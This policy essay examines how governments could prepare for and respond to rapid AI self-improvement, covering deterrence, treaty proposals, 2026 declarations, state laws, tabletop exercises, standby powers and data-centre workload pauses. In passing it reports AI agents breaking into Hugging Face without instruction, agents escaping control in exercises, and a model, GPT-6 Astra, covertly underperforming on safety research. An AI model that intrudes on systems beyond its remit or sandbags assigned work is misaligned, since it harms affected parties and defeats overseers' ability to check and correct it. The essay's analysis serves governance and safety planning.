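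In Conitzer's game, a credible threat of sabotage makes starting less attractive. At *d* = 0.75, a country gains 0.25 by starting, so an expected loss of more than 0.25 from sabotage would persuade it to wait. The threat could work even on a government that underestimates the danger of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

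*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may improve security and surveillance so much that secret sabotage stops working. If projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. That would be dangerously unstable, because a government might wrongly assume that its rival wouldn't risk war over a training run and realize its mistake too late.

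The threat also works only if a country notices a surge in time. A rival could speed up its research with better software and no new buildings, so satellites might not detect it. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was progressing, and spies would usually see less. A country could miss a real surge or attack a data centre that was only serving customers. Even a successful attack would not destroy what the researchers had learned.

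Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these dangers. They want countries to say in advance which actions would provoke which response, to build data centres away from cities, and to allow inspections that distinguish threatening projects from ordinary services. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to accept inspections, so deterrence could lead to an agreement. But deterrence could also make an agreement harder to reach, because inspecting a data centre teaches inspectors how to disable it.

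### Negotiating a slowdown

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a negotiated alternative called Plan A. It presents the plan as a detailed scenario in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The central element of the Plan A scenario is a joint system for regulating AI. According to *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, a series of shocks like the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview convinces the US government that it cannot control events while the race continues. The government also concludes that China would carry on if the US slowed down alone. The two countries therefore agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions.

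AI would keep advancing under the ban. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a cautious decade in which researchers work on AI safety and countries spread AI's power widely. Change would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would gain time to deal with superintelligence but would have to manage social upheaval during the slowdown.

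*AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, a blog analysis, describes AI 2040 as a bargain over compute. The plan assumes that the most dangerous progress depends on large data centres and scarce chips, which other countries can monitor. Research would become open, and many companies and countries would catch up with the leaders, so that no small group of executives or officials could gain sole control of superintelligence.

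This openness makes secret projects less rewarding, because others can soon match a private lead. But it has two drawbacks. Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race strongest when rivals are nearly level, as they would be under Plan A. Published algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a violator needs. The plan therefore relies heavily on inspectors detecting violations early. On the other hand, a country with a large secret lead is the most likely target for sabotage, so keeping rivals level could lower the risk of war.

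A stricter proposal would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a possible treaty. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but argues that racing is even more dangerous than these drawbacks. In Conitzer's terms, the proposal depends on governments believing that *d* is well above 1, while Plan A also offers something to those who mainly fear that a rival will win.

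### Smaller steps between rivals

Countries can reduce the danger without first agreeing on a pause. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share incident reports, develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators, and fund research into verification. They also suggest that countries run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and that each country say whether and how it would try to deter another from scaling up automated AI research.

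Incident sharing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. If similar agents broke into a Chinese company, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A prompt report from the developer, through a channel that both governments already trusted, would make that mistake less likely.

None of these steps slows self-improvement, and each has limits. Companies will not want to reveal how they make research faster, and a government may hide an incident that embarrasses it. But the steps are useful whether *d* is large or small, so governments that disagree about the danger can still take them. The steps would also shorten the response delay, because officials would already know whom to call and what information to ask for.

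### What governments have agreed so far

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, support verification, and call countries together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

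Such a meeting could save weeks of argument about who should respond, if countries had already agreed on the threshold. But the leaders only asked countries to "explore" the institution. Testing before deployment could also miss a model that a company uses only for its own research. The signatories included Germany, Canada and Australia. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed.

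The Future of Life Institute welcomed the appeal but wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Most of the signatories would find this difficult, because the leading developers are not in their countries. Brakel also called for more investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, which fits the finding by Baker and colleagues that the technical layers are the least ready.

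France did sign the next declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), they will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering risks such as loss of control, and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The signatories accept safety standards across a model's whole life, which could include its use inside a company.

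This would make developers easier to compare, but the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call therefore falls well short of Anthropic's conditions, which require an agreed trigger, verification, and participation by the other leading developers.

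Two later initiatives aim to include more countries. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China.

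A year is quick for diplomacy, but AI will make two years' worth of progress in that time if it keeps advancing at twice its earlier pace. An earlier campaign shows how easily such deadlines slip. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Five weeks before that date, Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework.

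The United States and China matter most to any such agreement, and they increasingly disagree about how to govern AI. In July 2026, all 193 UN members were invited to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes that meeting and the G7 summit in Évian as signs of the split.

President Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). By November he accepted that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. But he told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

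Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay from the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay does not commit China to a pause or to inspections, and its warning could serve diplomatic purposes as well as express real concern. Still, it suggests at least some people close to the Chinese leadership take the danger seriously.

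If the United States estimates the danger, *d*, at below 1 and China estimates it at above 1, better inspections alone will not make waiting stable. The United States would still expect to gain by starting, and China would have to decide whether to follow. An agreement would then need penalties or other benefits large enough to change the American decision, or evidence that raises the American estimate of the danger.

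## How quickly governments act, and what they could prepare

Until countries agree on limits, each government would have to respond to a surge in AI capability with its own laws and agencies. Recent American experience suggests how long that takes. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and in June 2026 the federal government used an existing power to force two models off the market.

### How long new laws take

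| Law | Introduced | Signed | Takes effect | Reports or audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

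New York's law will take effect 22 months after it was introduced and about a year after the governor signed it. California's law took just under 12 months from introduction to effect, or 23 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

The Paypers describes the New York and California duties in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls Illinois's law the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Once such laws are in force, officials can learn of an accident within days. But the deadlines for reporting incidents would not apply if research simply became very fast, because that is not an accident.

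Even some serious accidents fall outside the rules. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that neither the California nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Bills in Congress would go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover cases where an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up AI research. But Congress may take a long time to act on it. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, was still pending more than a year later.

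### The June 2026 export-control order

The federal government moved much faster when it already had the power to act. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the case. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

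The episode lasted 19 days, far less than the time between signing and taking effect for any of the three state laws. Governments can therefore use existing powers within days, but new laws take a year or two, so a government that expects to need a power during a surge has to obtain it beforehand.

The case also shows the drawbacks of using a power meant for something else. Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, so the controls set no standard for how dangerous a model must be or what its developer must do to get it back. The models returned in under three weeks, which could mean that Anthropic fixed a real problem or that the order was a mistake. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the government's reasons. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's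 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

The government also applied pressure beyond what the executive order set out. At its request, OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the order says otherwise. Companies have to guess what such a system requires. Withdrawing a model from customers does not necessarily stop its developer from using it for research, the use that matters most for self-improvement.

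### What officials do in exercises

A legal power is not enough if officials cannot decide when to use it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three simulated crises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to large-scale cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model. Halfway through, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

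The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They also did not know which power grids, hospitals and government systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help. The government had also publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure.

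RAND has run similar exercises in which participants play the most senior members of the US National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one that begins with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week into the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents, so they needed to identify the attacker quickly. They wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

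Another scenario starts with news that China will spend $200 billion to build, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. A US company then says it has built AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures that would bypass normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. People who disagree this deeply are unlikely to reach agreement during a crisis.

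These exercises are weak evidence about how a real government would perform. RAND's American sessions last two hours, with 10 to 16 players who do no preparation and discuss options that their fictional staff present. People who have just faced a crisis without a plan will naturally say they want one. The European finding about thresholds is somewhat stronger because it describes how the officials spent their time. A better test would give half the groups an agreed threshold and a written plan, then compare how quickly each group acts and how good its decisions are.

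The scenarios also centre on an attack or a rival's programme, not on research that speeds up from week to week. Chan and colleagues cite Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercise based on *AI 2027*, and RAND's cyber surprise scenario as examples of war games about an intelligence explosion itself. To test response delay properly, a game should let AI improve while the players deliberate, so a measure that would have worked in the first round may fail by the third.

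### Which decisions cannot wait

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining the past century compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer one Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision forced within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

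Governments have reason to prepare for more than AI safety, because some problems arise before superintelligent AI exists to solve them, or have solutions that are available only now. A sceptic might reply that governments should concentrate on making AI safe, since other preparations will not matter if superintelligent AI turns against people, and it can solve the remaining problems if it does what people want. Forethought accepts this for some problems. For example, there is little point in spending heavily on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better.

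| Problem | Why it may be too late to wait | What could start now |
|---|---|---|
| A leader or company uses AI to seize power | AI well short of superintelligence may be enough, and the winner would control later systems | Spread data centres and access to frontier AI across democratic countries |
| Governments need new treaties and institutions | Negotiations take years, even with excellent advice | Begin the design and the talks |
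| Countries compete over autonomous weapons and resources in space | Early rules can last for decades | Agree on rules while they are still being written |
| Leaders do not understand the technology | People learn slowly and hold office for years | Teach officials, and choose competent and responsible ones |
| One country could keep all the gains | The winner would have little reason to share | Make a binding deal before anyone knows who will win |

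The last row depends on uncertainty. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of ending up with everything and an 80% chance of ending up with nothing. A deal that guarantees it 20% gives the same share on average but is worth more, because the first part of a vast fortune pays for the most important things. If value rises with the square root of the share, the guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20. But once a country knows it has won, it would lose by keeping the deal, and Forethought concedes that making such a promise credible would be very hard.

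Most of these problems concern power and institutions, so better AI advice cannot do much to speed up solving them. The case for early action is weaker where AI can help a government make a good decision quickly. For instance, Forethought thinks detailed preparations for nanotechnology can mostly wait, although it would still like a few people to develop expertise.

### Standby powers

A standby power is a legal power that a legislature grants in advance for officials to use only under stated conditions. With one in place, governments would avoid most of the delay of passing a law when they need to respond. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allow AI development or deployment to continue only if a developer meets requirements such as monitoring its automated research closely, consulting more people outside the company, or keeping capability gains within a set limit for a given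 period. Amodei's proposed legislation includes some powers of this kind.

The June case suggests what such a law should contain. For example, the law could let a regulator limit automated research for 60 days if two independent evaluators find that a company is progressing at more than three times an agreed baseline rate. The limit would apply to every company above that pace. The regulator would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for ending the limit early, and a company could appeal to a court.

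An expiry date is a weak limit on a power if the official who uses the power can also renew it alone. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later. Requiring the legislature to approve each extension would be a much stronger limit.

Choosing the condition is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has begun an $875,000 project on the subject, notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. Forethought proposes marking the start of an intelligence explosion at a clear point, such as when AI has automated half of machine learning researchers' work. That would help people notice a gradual change. But companies could disagree for months about whether they had reached half, so this threshold works better as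 a signal to prepare than as a condition for stopping research.

Even a good alarm will often be wrong if dangerous surges are rare. Suppose a surge has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, and the alarm detects 90% of surges but also goes off in 10% of years without one. Each year, the chance of a correct alarm is 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so only about a third of alarms would be real. Acting on them would still make sense if a correct response prevented more than about twice as much harm as a mistaken one caused. A short limit on automated research might pass that test, while a year-long halt would require a much greater danger or better evidence.

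### Pausing specific work in data centres

Governments could limit the harm from a mistaken response by stopping only the computing that causes concern. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data centre operators and AI companies develop ways to pause specific research workloads. If automated research used 15% of a data centre's chips, an order could stop that work and leave the other 85% to serve customers, whereas cutting power to the building would stop both.

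Before an emergency, the company would have to label its jobs by purpose and regularly save copies of unfinished training runs, so that work could resume after a pause with hours lost instead of months. The operator would also need a tested way to stop the labelled jobs, and a named official would need the legal authority to order the stop. Inspectors could then check records and power use to see whether the work had stopped.

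Some of the technical means for stopping AI work quickly already exist. OpenAI can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. A government order would take much longer if officials first had to find out which company ran the work, where it ran and whether the law let them stop it. Regular drills could reveal these gaps and provide measurements of the delay from order to effect, which are more reliable than estimates in planning documents.

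A company that wanted to evade the order could label research as customer service or move it to another country. Pausing specific workloads is therefore most useful when the company cooperates, as it probably would if its own agents had escaped its control. If the company did not cooperate, a government would need the kinds of inspection researchers have proposed for international agreements. Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to run certain tests and automated research on isolated networks, which would reduce the chance of needing an emergency stop.

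### Emergency plans

Chan and colleagues want governments to keep emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including kinds that cause mass unemployment, international conflict or a loss of control. A single plan for all of them would be too vague. If AI agents have escaped onto the internet, the government may need to isolate networks and ask other countries for help. But if a rival government launched an attack using AI agents, sharing everything with that government could make matters worse.

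The European exercises also suggest that a plan should include what to tell people. Participants thought specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. A hospital can act on a list of systems to disconnect, but not on a statement that AI risk has increased. Officials can write much of that list in advance.

IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, write guidelines for managing very rapid gains in AI capability. The guidelines would set risk thresholds, required levels of human supervision and the steps to take if a company crossed a threshold. Neither the government nor the companies would have to follow them exactly. IFP thinks most of the value would come from having both sides plan for what to do after such gains.

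IFP also proposes that if automated research became too dangerous, a company could shift chips and staff to safety research, to defences for society, or to helping customers use existing models, rather than simply stopping work. This would preserve more of its income and more of AI's benefits than a halt, so the company would have less reason to resist. But agents assigned to safety research may covertly underperform, as GPT-6 Astra did, so people or other systems would need to be able to check their results.

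### Expert staff and AI tools

Someone in government has to be able to judge whether a company's claim is true. IFP recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. It earlier proposed a staff of 184, and it wants some of them to work inside the AI companies. It also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official, because a correct warning could otherwise take weeks to pass through departments. Under its proposal, the White House would also decide in advance which agency leads on biology, computer security or finance.

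Even a larger staff would struggle to keep up if progress became ten times faster. The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that AI could advance faster than people can measure its capabilities, assess the risks and test safeguards. Governments may therefore need AI to read technical reports, look for unusual patterns and draft options. Forethought noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available models. It suggested changing the rules, agreeing on confidentiality with developers and training staff before an emergency.

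These tools create a conflict of interest if officials use a company's model to judge it. Officials could reduce this conflict by comparing models from several developers and keeping people who can do the most important checks themselves. Chan and colleagues also want safeguards on the government's use of AI, such as systems that must obey the law and tools that help the branches of government check each other. They suggest giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can help them detect and challenge abuses.

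### Defences that take years to build

Laws and plans would do little against a new virus without tests, protective equipment or factories to make medicines. Chan and colleagues recommend funding medical countermeasures against biological threats that AI makes easier to create. The exercises partly support this. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants on the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Participants ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the greatest need.

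Some parts of digital defence are also slow. AI may find a flaw in a water company's software in minutes, but the company may have to replace old equipment before it can fix the flaw. In the scenario with escaped agents, many participants wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends stronger infrastructure, more war games and wider AI expertise in government.

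Some RAND researchers would make such measures the centre of national strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose surviving the transition to AGI without trying to win a race or restrict the pace. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes another RAND strategy, called Freedom of Action. It involves spending money now on measures that keep options open, including visibility into computing power, technology for verifying agreements and "break-glass" plans for crises. RAND's Rachel Steratore also argues for preparing now in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

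Resilience works whichever country or company causes the problem. It also fits the view that AI will spread slowly and that governments should prepare for many kinds of surprise. But it cannot replace the ability to slow AI development. If attackers' tools improve tenfold while a country is building one new laboratory, the laboratory may be equipped for the wrong threat. Stockpiling medicine also would not help people regain control of an AI system that had become much more capable than they were.

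### What preparation could cost

Emergency powers can harm people even when the emergency is real. A government could declare a surge to punish a company it disliked, or exempt one that agreed to help it politically. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except a favourite. An order that stopped one developer for two months could erase its entire lead, since the top American companies have at times been only about that far apart.

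A government can also show favouritism by doing nothing, as the FlowGPT exercises showed. It may hesitate to act against a developer it has invested in or whose models it depends on for defence. Applying the same measured condition to every large developer would reduce both problems. So would giving the decision to an agency that does not buy from the companies or promote them. CAISI would not be fully independent, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

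Rules written early can become outdated before anyone uses them. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As algorithms improve, developers will need fewer calculations to train equally capable models, and the law would not cover models that fall below the threshold. A state department must recommend updated definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. A standby law could let an expert agency update its technical measures within limits, while leaving the law's purpose and maximum penalty to the legislature.

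Waiting for certainty can also lead to bad rules. IFP fears that a frightening incident would lead politicians to rush through crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Such a ban would slow useful applications as well as dangerous research. Politicians would have a better option if a narrower plan already existed.

IFP therefore favours near-term measures that target serious and irreversible harm, let existing AI keep spreading, and bring benefits even if automated research proves less dangerous than feared. The measures should also avoid putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage or creating powers that officials are likely to misuse. Disease surveillance and stronger infrastructure pass these tests easily, because epidemics and cyberattacks happen anyway. Expert staff, tested emergency contacts and secure AI tools would also be useful if AI advances at an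 ordinary pace.

Forethought compares preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see smoke. The comparison fits plans and drills, which cost little if nothing happens, better than standby powers, because a government could abuse a power to stop research as soon as it becomes law. That is a reason to build the measurements, staff and drills first, and to pass the power only with narrow conditions, court review and an expiry date. But if progress is already accelerating, waiting for perfect measurements may leave the government relying on whatever old power is available, as the Commerce Department did in June.
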